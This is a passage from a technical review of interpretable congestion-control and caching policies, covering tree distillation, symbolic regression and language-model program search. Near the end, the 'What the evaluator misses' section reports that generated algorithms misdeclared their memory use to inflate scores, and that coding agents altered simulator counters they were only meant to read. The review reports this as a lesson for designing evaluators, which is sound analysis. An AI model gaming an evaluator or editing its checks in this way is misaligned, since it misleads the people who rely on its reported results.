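These repairs are good evidence that trees are easier to modify than networks, but weaker evidence that people can read trees. Anyone can find the missing bitrates without the tree by counting the network's choices, and the published picture of the tree shows only its top four layers. The unrepaired tree also copied the network's fault. On a steady 1,300 kbps link, it scored 0.986 and the network 0.983, while a simple handwritten rule based on how much video is already buffered scored 1.050.

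Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a Metis tree cannot reproduce a neural network that carries hidden memory from step to step, and that they did not establish how well the trees work on unfamiliar traffic. For RouteNet, which plans routes across a whole network, Metis only estimates which routing choices mattered most and doesn't build a replacement.

### Trees on NVIDIA network cards

Hidden memory was the difficulty with RL-CC, the data-centre controller that Fuhrer and colleagues wanted to run on network cards. They first replaced its memory layer with a window of recent inputs, leaving a plain network with one hidden layer. This cut the time per decision from 450 microseconds to 17, still above the limit of about two.

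They then distilled the plain network. A single tree small enough for the card's memory did not perform well, so they used gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the trees before it. The result has up to ten trees, each at most four tests deep, and needs no more than 150 operations. The 500-fold speed-up is relative to the original network, while the trees are about 19 times faster than the plain network they copy.

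The trees seem to perform as well as the neural network they copy. In a simulator that gave both the same two-microsecond decision time, they delivered the same share of useful data, and their delays differed by about 1%. Fuhrer and colleagues trained the trees on recorded runs of the fully trained network, which is the plain copying that Ross and colleagues warn about. Congestion control may tolerate errors well enough for this method to work.

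On real network cards, how long each decision took affected the result. The table shows the share of the link's capacity that carried useful data when several machines sent to a single machine.

| Flows | Plain network | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

With 64 flows, the network lost about 60,000 packets per flow, while the trees lost fewer than two. With 16 flows, the network was still fast enough and did slightly better than the trees.

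Fuhrer and colleagues then compared the trees with two handwritten algorithms, DCQCN and Swift, on a live cluster of 64 machines with 100-gigabit links. Only the trees controlled congestion in all four kinds of test. With 2,048 flows converging on one machine, the trees lost 0.8 packets per flow, compared with 10.1 for Swift and 28.5 for DCQCN. DCQCN carried slightly more data in such tests but with much longer delays. The trial was realistic in that the trees ran on production hardware, but the traffic came from benchmarks that lasted a minute or less, so it was still some way from daily use in a commercial data centre. Swift was also the team's own reimplementation.

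The researchers found out what the controller had learned by feeding it nine combinations of past and present conditions and noting its outputs, not by reading the trees. For example, when the link had just gone from underused to exactly on target, the controller cut its rate by 8%, apparently because other senders were likely to speed up too.

### Pruning a tree without losing the return

An engineer who wants to read the policy needs a much smaller tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with a distilled tree of up to 1,024 leaves and prune it step by step. After each cut they run the policy again, and they keep the cut only if a non-inferiority test shows that the smaller tree's return is not worse by more than a set margin. They record every accepted cut so a reader can follow how the large tree became the small one.

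One pruning algorithm counts how often the policy visits each node of the tree and removes the least visited nodes in batches. If the return drops too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. This check is necessary because a rarely visited node may still be essential, such as one that handles a nearly full queue.

The minimum return for step *i* is

min(max(*R*ᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ),

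where *R*ᵢ₋₁ is the return after the previous accepted cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first cut must leave at least 190. If it leaves exactly 190, the next must leave at least 180, and so on down to 160. If a cut happens to raise the return to 230, the next minimum is still only 190, because Γ caps it.

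The rule therefore lets small losses add up until they reach the floor. Unlike a statistical non-inferiority test, it also compares averages without allowing for chance. In a simulated moon landing, the 1,024-leaf tree had an average return of 236.5, with a spread of 95.5 between runs. An average over 25 runs would be uncertain by about 19 points, so with a margin of 10 the rule could easily accept a bad cut or reject a good one. The recorded returns look just as noisy, falling to 137 at 121 leaves and recovering to 206 at only 32.

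Pruning can't recover performance lost during distillation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored 8,898 and the unpruned tree 5,023. An earlier tree by Bastani and colleagues scored 4,014 on the same task, much closer to its teacher's 4,189, but that teacher was weaker and the tree had 9,757 nodes. Such robots need finely graded forces, and each leaf of an ordinary tree can give only one fixed value, so the tree needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response.

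### SYMPOL: training the tree directly

Another way to get a small tree is to train it by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Meng and colleagues thought this was unlikely to match distillation. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each number in the policy would affect the return. In a tree, moving a threshold from 1.25 to 1.26 changes no action unless an observation falls between the two, so the gradient is nearly always zero.

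*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly using gradients. For an observation *x* and a threshold τ, SYMPOL computes 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*x* − τ)) and rounds the result to 0 or 1 to choose a branch. With a latency ratio of 1.30 and a threshold of 1.25, the value is 0.512, which rounds to 1 and selects the "above" branch. To compute the gradient, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve, here about 0.25, so training can adjust the threshold. It uses a similar method to change which input a node tests. The policy is an ordinary tree throughout training, so it doesn't need a final conversion that could lose information.

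Training such a tree is less stable than training a network, since a change near the top can send most observations down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network during training to estimate future returns, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

The trees had 50.5 nodes on average after redundant branches were removed. On a pendulum swing-up task, where a perfect score is zero, SYMPOL scored −323, a distilled tree limited to eight levels −854, and a neural network −191. On a moon-landing task, SYMPOL scored −57, the distilled tree −150, and the network 241. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree, which had up to 1,024 leaves, scored 233 on a version of the moon-landing task. The two distilled trees had different teachers, but the gap between their scores suggests that the poor scores come largely from keeping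 the trees small, and less from distillation itself.

Small trees make some faults visible. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and a tree trained with SYMPOL reached the goal every time. But Marton and colleagues could see from the tree that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which happened to lead to the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did the neural policies. They retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, and the agent then headed for the goal wherever they placed it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of repair. It uses a verifier to find states in which a SYMPOL tree can fail, then trains the tree further from those states.

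## How was a congestion control network turned into formulas?

An ordinary decision tree can output only as many different actions as it has leaves, while Aurora can change the sending rate by any amount up to 2.5%. Sharan and colleagues therefore let their student compute its action. SymbolicPCC, which they distilled from an Aurora-style network in 2022, is a decision tree that can have a formula in any test or leaf. (PCC stands for performance-oriented congestion control, the family of algorithms that Aurora belongs to.)

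### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression fixes the shape of a formula in advance, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. *Symbolic regression* searches for the shape as well. SymbolicPCC does this with *genetic programming*, which gplearn's *Introduction to GP* explains for users of that open-source library. The search program starts with many random formulas and scores how well each one fits the data. To choose a parent for the next generation, it takes the best of a few formulas drawn at random. It then alters the parent and repeats the process over many generations.

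Suppose a teacher raises the rate by 2% at a latency ratio of 1, leaves it unchanged at 1.2 and cuts it by 3% at 1.5. As fractions, the target values are 0.02, 0 and −0.03. The candidate "1.2 − ratio" gives 0.2, 0 and −0.3, with a mean squared error of 0.035. The candidate "0.1 × (1 − ratio)" gives 0, −0.02 and −0.05, with an error of 0.0004, so it is more likely to be chosen as a parent. In *crossover*, the program replaces a random part of the parent with a random part of another formula. If it replaces the 1 with the 1.2 from the first candidate, it gets 0.1 × (1.2 − ratio), which matches all three targets.

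In their appendix, Sharan and colleagues list four operations besides crossover. The program can copy a formula unchanged, swap single symbols, replace part of the formula with something random, or replace a part with a smaller piece of itself. The last operation keeps formulas short. Without such pressure, they tend to grow longer each generation while hardly fitting any better.

Genetic programming often redefines arithmetic operations to keep the search from crashing. In gplearn, for example, division returns 1 whenever the denominator is within 0.001 of zero. Anyone who reads or verifies a formula from such a search needs to know about these exceptions, because the printed formula doesn't show them.

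### From recorded runs to a tree

Sharan and colleagues trained their teacher network in Aurora's simulator, with the same three statistics and range of links. They then recorded complete runs in which the teacher always took its preferred action. Throughout the search, they used this one set of recordings to copy the teacher, without DAgger's later rounds of data collection.

The search could combine the statistics using arithmetic operators (including powers, logarithms and sines), comparisons, and the logical operators "and", "or" and "not". It could also use two functions on a series of past measurements. `slope_of` gives the average slope of the series, and `get_value_at` picks out one measurement. With `slope_of`, a formula can express "the delay has been rising" in one step instead of combining the ten separate values that Aurora's network receives. This helps because a random search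 is much more likely to find a short formula than a long one.

The tree grows as follows:

1. Start with a single unfinished leaf that receives all the recordings.
2. Take an unfinished leaf and look at the teacher's actions there. If they are nearly the same, output their average and close the leaf.
3. If they differ and the tree is not yet too deep, either split the leaf on a randomly guessed condition or give it a default action.
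4. If the tree is already at its maximum depth, run symbolic regression on the leaf's recordings, give the leaf a default action, or delete a larger part of the tree around it and search there again.
5. Repeat until no unfinished leaves remain or the search reaches its limit.

The algorithm chooses between the options in steps 3 and 4 with fixed probabilities. Slopes and logical operators allow too many conditions for an exhaustive search like CART's, so the algorithm guesses and later removes parts that don't work. The default actions are meant to filter out noise in the teacher's behaviour, so the student sometimes departs from its teacher by design. Sharan and colleagues give the measure of fit as cross-entropy in the main text and as mean squared error in the appendix.

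The policy also keeps a flag from one monitor interval to the next to record whether the sender is recovering from congestion. A longer history of measurements could serve the same purpose, but the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the length of the history.

### Reading the tree

Sharan and colleagues number the nodes of the finished tree and explain most of them. On the example link, whose queue holds up to 1,000 packets, a run goes roughly as follows.

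At first the queue is empty. Node 1 tests whether the latency gradient is close to 0 and both ratios are close to 1, and if so the sender raises its rate. Once more than 150 packets are in flight, the queue begins to build. Node 2 tests whether the latency gradient has been rising, and if so the sender raises its rate by less. Node 3 handles cases where the rate started too low or node 2 has held it back too much. Node 4 tests for serious congestion, indicated by a rise in both the latency gradient and the latency ratio. The nodes below node 4 cut the rate and set the flag to 1.

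Node 6 reads the flag. While the flag is 1, nodes 7 and 8 handle the recovery in two stages, first when the latency gradient levels off and then when it falls. When conditions are steady again, node 11 resets the flag to 0. The flag does the same job as `draining` in the toy program of the first section.

This tree suggests that the policy copes with random loss because a 1% loss rate leaves the sending ratio close to 1 and the test for serious congestion uses only delay. It also suggests testing the policy with a ten-packet queue. Congestion adds hardly any delay there, so node 4 can barely detect it. The losses would still raise the sending ratio and make the test at node 1 fail, but whether the sender then slows down enough depends on the remaining nodes.

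### Four contexts, four sets of formulas

Sharan and colleagues found that one set of formulas was not versatile enough for all links, so they also built a *branched* version with four sets. To divide up the links, they ran the original teacher on a grid of bandwidths, delays, queue sizes and loss rates and recorded its return on each. The k-means clustering algorithm then grouped similar returns, and two standard checks supported using four groups. The lowest and highest conditions in each group became the boundaries of a *context*.

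| Context | Bandwidth (packets per second) | Latency (seconds) | Random loss | Typical return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100–200 | 0.35–0.5 | 4–5% | 96 |
| 2 | 200–250 | 0.25–0.35 | 2–3% | 577 |
| 3 | 250–350 | 0.15–0.25 | 2–3% | 1,046 |
| 4 | 350–500 | 0.05–0.15 | 0–2% | 1,517 |

Queue size had no clear relation to the return, so all four contexts cover the full range of queue sizes. For each context, the researchers trained a new network only on its links and distilled that network into a separate tree. The four trees have much the same structure as the original. They differ mainly in their thresholds and the size of their actions, which determine how soon and how strongly the sender reacts.

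At run time, the sender has to choose a tree using only its three statistics. SymbolicPCC does this with *nearest-neighbour classification*. It compares the current statistics with stored ones from training and picks the context that the closest matches belong to. It also stores its recent choices to avoid erratic jumps between contexts that don't border each other.

This choice can't be very precise, because the statistics are ratios and slopes, which are similar on fast and slow links. The sending ratio indicates the loss rate, but contexts 2 and 3 have the same range of loss rates, so only changes in delay can distinguish them.

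The contexts also leave large gaps. A link that carries 400 packets per second with a latency of 0.4 seconds belongs to none of them, since context 4 allows at most 0.15 seconds and context 1 at most 200 packets per second. Many satellite links have this combination of a good data rate and a long delay. Together, the four contexts cover a quarter of the combinations of bandwidth and latency in the original training range. With random loss included, they cover about 7%, and no context includes loss rates between 3% and 4%. The sender always picks the tree that matches the link most closely, but on most links in the original range, that tree's teacher never trained on such a link.

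### Speed and accuracy

Sharan and colleagues tested the policies in Mininet on a link with 30 milliseconds of latency and a 1,000-packet queue. In one test, the link carried 30 Mbps and randomly dropped 1% of packets according to the text, or 2% according to the figure's caption. In the other, the capacity alternated between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds, with no random loss. The errors in the table are the mean squared difference between throughput and link capacity, both in Mbps.

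| Controller | Operations per decision | Time per decision (µs) | Throughput, lossy link (Mbps) | Squared error, lossy link | Squared error, alternating link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | – | under 10 | 1.27 | 823.02 | 126.07 |
| BBR | – | under 10 | 25.76 | 92.96 | 123.82 |
| Aurora | 1,488 | 864 | 27.55 | 26.29 | 53.22 |
| Aurora, 80% pruned | 298 | 769 | 26.42 | 48.13 | 79.80 |
| Aurora, 95% pruned | 74 | 703 | 25.97 | 83.66 | 103.53 |
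| SymbolicPCC, plain | 48 | 23 | 28.40 | 7.29 | 85.03 |
| SymbolicPCC, branched | 63 | 37 | 28.55 | 4.14 | 43.83 |

On the lossy link, both symbolic versions beat their teacher, Aurora. The gap is only 3% or 4% in throughput, but it looks larger in squared error because squaring gives most of the weight to a few deep drops. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 5.1 Mbps for Aurora, 2.7 for the plain version and 2.0 for the branched one.

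On the alternating link, the plain version had a larger typical error than its teacher, Aurora (9.2 Mbps against 7.3). Even a copy of Aurora with 80% of its weights removed did slightly better than the plain version. The branched version did best, with an error of 6.6 Mbps. Sharan and colleagues say in their abstract that their rules "preserve and often improve performance", but in these two tests that is true only of the branched version.

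The branched version comes from four specialised teachers, while Aurora is a single network for all links. Specialised training, rather than the use of formulas, could therefore account for the whole improvement on the alternating link. The fair comparison would be with the four teachers, joined by the same nearest-neighbour choice, but the results don't include it. The errors also come from 25-second runs in which the capacity changed only four times, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs.

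Sharan and colleagues report a 23-fold speed-up over Aurora for the branched version, and the plain version is 38 times as fast as Aurora. Little of this gain comes from doing less arithmetic. The network with 95% of its weights removed needs 74 operations, about as many as the formulas, but it still takes 703 microseconds. Most of Aurora's time must therefore go to something else, probably the general-purpose software that runs the network. A modern processor can do 1,500 multiplications and additions in around a microsecond, so an engineer could likely get much of the speed-up by rewriting Aurora's network as plain code.

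### Do formulas generalise better than networks?

It is unusual for a student model to outperform the teacher it copies. Sharan and colleagues suggest that a symbolic policy suits congestion control better than a neural network does because the task is inherently rule-based. To test this, they separated the effect of distillation from that of the symbolic form by first distilling Aurora into a neural network half its size, then distilling that network into formulas.

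| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Aurora | 832 |
| Half-size network distilled from Aurora | 641 |
| Formulas distilled from the half-size network | 687 |

The formulas scored 7% higher than the network they were copied from, and Sharan and colleagues conclude that the symbolic form by itself helps generalisation. But the formulas scored 17% lower than Aurora, so in this test two rounds of distillation reduced the score by more than the symbolic form raised it.

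The half-size network may also have been an unusually weak teacher. Its return was 23% lower than Aurora's, whereas removing half of Aurora's weights directly had reduced throughput on the lossy link by only 2%. If the half-size network copied Aurora badly, the student could improve on it just by smoothing out its errors, which the default actions are meant to do. The experiment shows that formulas can beat a mediocre network, but a larger effect, repeated with several teachers and with the default actions turned off, would be better evidence for the symbolic form.

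### Untested conditions

The links in these tests lie outside the training range. With packets of 1,500 bytes, 30 Mbps is 2,500 packets per second, five times the fastest link in training, and the latency of 30 milliseconds is below the training minimum of 50. Sharan and colleagues deliberately tested outside the training range to check robustness, emulating links of up to 100 Mbps, with up to a second of latency and up to 8% loss. Good results on such links count in favour of SymbolicPCC. But a link of 2,500 packets per second fits none of the four contexts, so a match between the link and the training can't explain the branched version's success there.

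In further tests, the researchers varied one condition at a time and kept the others at a bandwidth of 30 Mbps, a delay of 30 milliseconds, a queue of 1,000 packets and no loss. The branched version kept the link almost fully used in most of these tests and did better than the other controllers. The tests don't cover combinations, such as a fast link with both a long delay and a short queue.

All the tests used one sender, and Sharan and colleagues leave fairness to future work. This omission matters because Aurora shares links poorly with other senders. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), for instance, two Aurora senders in a simulated data centre never settled into a stable division of the link, and formulas that copy Aurora faithfully would probably have the same problem.

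Neither the paper nor its appendix formally verifies the formulas, so SymbolicPCC is "verifiable" only in the sense that a person can read it. It would need to be rewritten without floating-point arithmetic to run in the Linux kernel.

### Later work

*WAPI-Integrated Congestion Control and Adaptive Transmission for Power IoT* (Lu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor, SymDistill-CC, which is designed for wireless devices in electricity grids. It keeps the recorded runs, genetic search, clustering by reward and nearest-neighbour choice, but uses three contexts instead of four. It adds a penalty for long formulas and selects candidates partly by the reward they collect in the network, instead of only by how well they copy the teacher. In simulation, one decision took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 12.6 for Aurora and 1.8 for CUBIC.

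SymDistill-CC was also tested for fairness, with five flows sharing one link. Fairness was measured with Jain's index, (Σ*x*)² / (*n*Σ*x*²), where *x* is each flow's throughput and *n* is the number of flows. The index equals 1 when all flows get the same throughput. SymDistill-CC scored 0.9 and Aurora 0.78, but these scores conflict with the throughputs reported beside them. SymDistill-CC's flows ranged from 2.8 to 3.2 Mbps, which implies an index above 0.99, and Aurora's ranged from 2.2 to 3.8 Mbps, which implies at least 0.92. Both the scores and the throughputs indicate that SymDistill-CC was fairer, but the size of the difference is unclear.

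Other researchers changed the search. Martins, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Congestion Control via Deep Symbolic Regression*, used a neural network that writes candidate formulas symbol by symbol and learns from how well they fit. They worked at Ericsson on the links between the radio units and the processing units of mobile base stations. To get recordings of long delays and losses, they replaced half of the teacher's actions with random ones. The best policy is a single formula:

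cos( *R* + 2*R* / ( *I* / (*q*³ + (*R* − *I*)/*I*) + *R* ) )

Here *I* is the time between packets, *R* is the round-trip time, and *q* is *R* divided by the lowest round-trip time so far. The result lies between −1 and 1. The sender converts it to a number between 0.8 and 1.5, then multiplies its rate by that number.

Martins and colleagues write that the benefit of the cosine is not immediately clear, but the formula is easier to follow after some algebra. Let *n* = *R*/*I*, the number of packets sent per round trip. With an empty queue, *q* is 1 and the second term becomes 2*n*²/(*n*² + 1). If *R* is small enough to ignore and the conversion is linear, a sender with one packet per round trip raises its rate by 34%, a sender with two by 14% and a sender with ten by 1%. Slow senders therefore tend to catch up with fast ones, as Martins and colleagues had noticed in their plots.

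The formula also has a weakness. The rate falls only when the number inside the cosine is between about 2.01 and 4.27, and the second term is always below 2. The sender can therefore slow down only because of the first term, the absolute round-trip time, which depends on the length of the cable as well as the queue. Because a cosine rises again after π, a long enough round trip would make the sender speed up. The round-trip times in the simulations were evidently too short for this, as no packets were lost. With up to 40 senders on the link, the formula's delay and link use worsened more slowly than the teacher's, although the recordings came from runs with only one or two senders.

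SymbolicPCC did not tune the constants in its formulas after fitting them. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) needed this step to raise the return on two standard balancing tasks. Even after tuning, their formulas had average returns similar to the networks' but more long-lasting bad runs.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the search for formulas. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled a neural network that divides a 5G network's capacity among three kinds of traffic, and tested the result on live equipment with 14 phones. Formulas over the twelve raw measurements achieved 58% of the original network's reward. The researchers then had experts define four concepts, such as channel quality and the load on each kind of traffic, and trained encoders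 to compute them from the measurements. Formulas over these concepts reached 78%, and a neural network over the same concepts reached 87%. The median decision took 95 microseconds, compared with 2,100 for the original network. The formulas are short and sensible, but checking the whole controller also means checking the trained encoders and a small neural network that flags risky actions.

Short formulas can still be puzzling. Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, distilled a policy that splits a company's traffic between a private link and the public internet. One formula had an average reward of −6.29, almost the same as the teacher's −6.28, but it sends more traffic to the internet link when that link loses more packets. Singh and colleagues suspect that this works because other senders back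 off after losses and leave capacity free. Changing the term because it looks wrong might therefore make the controller worse.

The newest variant uses a language model for the translation. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), the teacher is also a language model, which adjusts the congestion window. The researchers logged its measurements and decisions and asked GPT-5 to summarise them as a rule-based algorithm. According to the resulting rules, the teacher enlarges the window only after a period with no retransmissions, steady delay and throughput that isn't falling. The rules match the logged behaviour closely and are easier to read than any of the formulas above.

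## Can the algorithm be found without a neural teacher?

Distilling a tree or formula requires a trained network to copy. A search program can instead judge candidate algorithms directly, using the same simulator and score that trained the network. Researchers tried this for congestion control in 2013, five years before Aurora.

### Remy: a rule table refined where senders use it most

Remy, which Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013) presented in *TCP ex Machina*, computes a congestion control algorithm from a range of networks, a pattern of traffic and an objective, all of which the user supplies. For the general-purpose versions, the networks had capacities of 10 to 20 Mbps, round-trip times of 100 to 200 milliseconds and up to 16 senders. Each sender's score was

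log(throughput) − δ × log(delay),

where δ sets the importance of delay. The logarithm favours fair shares, because a sender that drops from 2 Mbps to 1 loses far more points than another gains by going from 10 to 11.

A sender running Remy's algorithm keeps track of three quantities:

- the average time between acknowledgements, with recent ones counting most;
- the average time between the sending of the packets they acknowledge;
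- the latest round-trip time divided by the lowest so far.

A table divides the possible values into boxes and gives three settings for each box. At every acknowledgement, the sender looks up its box, multiplies its congestion window by *m*, adds *b* packets, and leaves at least *r* milliseconds between packets. If a box has *m* = 0.98 and *b* = 3, a window of 150 packets stays at 150, since 0.98 × 150 + 3 = 150. Any other window moves 2% of the way towards 150 with each acknowledgement, so a window of 300 would shrink to about 157 after 150 acknowledgements. Two senders in the same box therefore move towards the same window, which may be one reason Winstein and Balakrishnan saw new senders get an even share within little more than one round trip.

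The table ignores packet loss on purpose. An algorithm that keeps queues short causes few losses, and random losses then don't slow it down.

Remy builds the table as follows:

1. Start with one rule for all situations, with *m* = 1, *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.01.
2. Draw at least 16 networks from the stated range and simulate 100 seconds on each, with every sender using the table.
3. Take the rule that the senders use most. Try about 100 changes to its settings on the same networks, keep the best one, and repeat until no change helps.
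4. Do the same for the other rules, in order of use.
5. After every four passes, split the most-used rule at the median of each quantity. This gives eight smaller boxes, which Remy then improves separately.

The table thus becomes most detailed for the situations that senders meet most often. Remy tests each rule change with all senders using it, so a change that only lets one sender take capacity from another does not raise the score. Aurora trained without other senders, so its training did not include this test.

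The search took three to five days of processor time per table, which is a few hours on a large server. The tables had between 162 and 204 rules. Winstein and Balakrishnan tested them in ns-2, a separate network simulator, with eight senders on a 15 Mbps link with a 150-millisecond round trip. The comparison below uses the table optimized with the least weight on delay.

| Compared with | Median throughput | Median queueing delay |
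|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 1.7 times as high | 3.4 times lower |
| Compound (then the Windows default) | 2.1 times as high | 2.7 times lower |
| Vegas | 3.1 times as high | 1.2 times lower |
| XCP (needs help from routers) | 1.4 times as high | 4.3 times lower |

This link lay within the range Remy had designed for, and all eight senders ran the same table. Results were mixed when Remy senders competed with other algorithms. A Remy sender got 2.04 Mbps and a competing CUBIC sender got 1.31 when both sent short files with pauses between them. When the pauses were only 10 milliseconds, a Remy sender got 2.28 Mbps and a competing Compound sender got 3.9.

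Winstein and Balakrishnan wrote that they didn't know why the tables worked so well, and that working out the purpose of the rules would take reverse engineering. They also tried to write a better algorithm by hand and failed.

### PolicySmith: a language model writes the candidates

A language model can search over ordinary programs instead of tables. PolicySmith, the system that Dwivedula and colleagues built, has four parts, and the search goes round them in a loop:

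1. A person writes a *template*, which fixes most of the program and describes the one missing function: its inputs, its output and the kinds of code it may contain.
2. The *generator*, a language model, writes candidates for that function.
3. The *checker* rejects candidates that break the rules and returns the error messages to the generator.
4. The *evaluator* runs each remaining candidate and gives it a score.
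5. The best candidates so far go into the next prompt as examples, and the generator writes a new batch.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve use a loop similar to the genetic programming behind SymbolicPCC, except that a language model makes the changes. Because the model was trained on a lot of code, its changes are more likely to make sense than random swaps of symbols.

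The main test was caching. A cache keeps copies of data that programs may need again, and when it is full it must discard something. In PolicySmith's template, the missing function gives each object a score, and the cache discards the lowest-scoring object. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, wrote 500 candidates per search, 25 in each of 20 rounds. The first prompt contained two textbook rules, which keep the most recently used and the most frequently used objects. The evaluator replayed one recorded trace of disk requests and counted how often the cache lacked the requested object.

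The team ran eight searches, each on a different trace, and every search found a rule that matched or beat all 14 established algorithms on that trace. This is partly a selection effect, because each rule was chosen from 500 candidates for its performance on that trace. The team therefore also ran each rule on the rest of the collection its trace came from.

| Collection | Share of traces on which each rule beat all 14 algorithms |
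|---|---|
| CloudPhysics (105 traces) | 48%, 42%, 14%, 31% |
| Microsoft Research Cambridge (14 traces) | 57%, 64%, 57%, 21% |

The Microsoft percentages correspond to 8, 9, 8 and 3 traces out of 14, so they seem to include the trace used in the search. Even so, 48% is a strong result, because it is hard to beat every other algorithm on a trace. When the same group later compared 17 established caching algorithms on CloudPhysics traces, none was the best on even half of them. But the established algorithm GDSF had a better average than any of the new rules in both collections. The language model cost about $7 for all eight searches.

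The best CloudPhysics rule is 21 lines long. It gives an object 20 points for each past access, subtracts one point for every 500 bytes of size and one for every 300 units of time since the last access, and adds or subtracts fixed bonuses. Each line is easy to follow, although nobody could explain why the number is 300 and not 400. One line looks like a mistake because it compares the time of an object's last access, which is a timestamp, with the 75th percentile of the objects' ages, which is a duration. The search kept the line because the rule as a whole scored well. A programmer can spot the line and test a corrected version.

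Congestion control in the Linux kernel was a harder test. The missing function sets the congestion window from inputs such as the previous window, the lowest round-trip time, the data in flight and a smoothed history of the last ten round trips. The kernel's eBPF verifier checked the candidates. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed at the first attempt, whereas 92% had compiled at the first attempt for caching. Another 19 passed after the generator was given the error messages. Most of the errors were floating-point arithmetic and divisions without a test for zero.

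On the 12 Mbps test link, the candidates that passed varied widely in how much of the link they used, and their average queueing delays ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. At that speed, a 40-millisecond delay means 40 packets are waiting. The team wanted to test whether generated code could run safely in the kernel, not to find a better algorithm. They reported no comparison with CUBIC or BBR, so PolicySmith's good results are all in caching.

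A search can also start from a complete algorithm. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to improve BBR's code. In emulation, the improved version performed 27% better than the default BBR.

### What the evaluator misses

A search like this can raise an algorithm's score by exploiting gaps in the evaluator. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) repeated the caching search with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and let it write the whole algorithm instead of one function. The simulator relies on each algorithm to declare how many bytes of metadata it keeps per object, and counts those bytes against the size of the cache. Several candidates, including the best one, declared 16 bytes but used up to 40, which raised their scores by letting the simulated cache exceed its size limit.

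The researchers also gave the job to coding agents, which could inspect and edit the simulator's code. Four of the ten resulting algorithms changed internal counters they were only supposed to read. Another had a bug that released the same memory twice, which can crash a program, and none of the tests triggered it.

A neural policy can exploit a badly chosen reward or a flaw in the simulated network, but it only outputs actions, so it can't alter the simulator's bookkeeping. A narrow template gives generated code the same limits. But a template that is too narrow leaves few algorithms for the search to explore. When the model could only choose among eight objects preselected by a textbook rule, the best result was almost identical to that of the rule itself.

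*Vulcan* takes a middle approach. The model writes a function that stores nothing between calls, and it can request ready-made statistics, such as moving averages and percentiles, from a library that people have checked. It writes in Anvil, a small language without pointers, recursion or unbounded loops. Every valid Anvil program finishes and doesn't touch other memory, provided the library does the same. The word "verifiable" in the paper's title refers only to the safety of the code.

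The restrictions didn't hurt performance in a test on renting cloud computers. Some machines are cheap but can become unavailable at any moment, and the job must be finished by a deadline for as little money as possible. *Vulcan*'s program saved nearly 4.9 times as much over a simple greedy rule as the best handwritten program did, and 1.7 times as much as a program from an unrestricted search with the same budget. Its central idea is easy to read, since it treats cheap machines as scarce if they have been available less than 35% of the time, or less than 50% and only in short stretches. The search cost $11 and took two and a half hours. Dwivedula and colleagues list congestion control as a task that would fit this design, but their three case studies cover other systems.

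### GenCC: generating only the utility function

*Utility Function is All You Need* (Rozen-Schiff, Schiff and Schmid, 2026) presents GenCC, a framework in which the language model writes even less. GenCC keeps a complete protocol of the same kind as Vivace, and the model writes only the *utility function*, the formula that scores each sending rate the protocol tries.

A toy utility function shows how much depends on it:

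utility = rate − 20 × rate × loss.

On the 30 Mbps example link with a full queue, a sender at 28 Mbps loses no packets and scores 28. At 32 Mbps it loses 2 of every 32 packets, or 6.25%, and scores 32 − 40 = −8, so the protocol slows it down. Changing the weight from 20 to 5, with no change to the protocol's code, would reduce the penalty from 40 to 10 and raise the score at 32 Mbps to 22.

GenCC had to serve five connections whose minimum needs differed by a factor of ten, on links too slow for all of them. It was compared with Hercules, a protocol with a handwritten utility function for such mixtures. The function subtracts penalties for packet loss, rising delay and unsteady delay, each multiplied by a factor that grows from near 0 to near 1 as a connection goes from its minimum rate to its maximum. A connection short of capacity therefore responds little to congestion, while one with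 plenty reduces its rate.

The researchers compared four ways of guiding the model, GPT-5:

- *Zero-shot* only asks for a function and specifies its inputs.
- *One-shot* adds Hercules' function as an example to improve on.
- *Math-CoT* explains the mathematical properties that the function should have and takes the model through them.
- *Evolve* starts from Hercules' function and afterwards always shows the best function so far, together with its least satisfied connection.

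They sent real traffic between cloud machines in Chicago and Atlanta and limited the capacity to imitate three kinds of access link. Math-CoT and Evolve did best, with these gains over Hercules:

| Network | Capacity | Round-trip time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 10 Mbps | 60 ms | 67% |
| Cellular | 20 Mbps | 40 ms | 37% |
| Broadband | 50 Mbps | 20 ms | 142% |

The gain is in the share of its required rate that the worst-served connection receives. On the broadband link, that share was 2.4 times as high as under Hercules, but the link's total throughput did not increase by the same factor.

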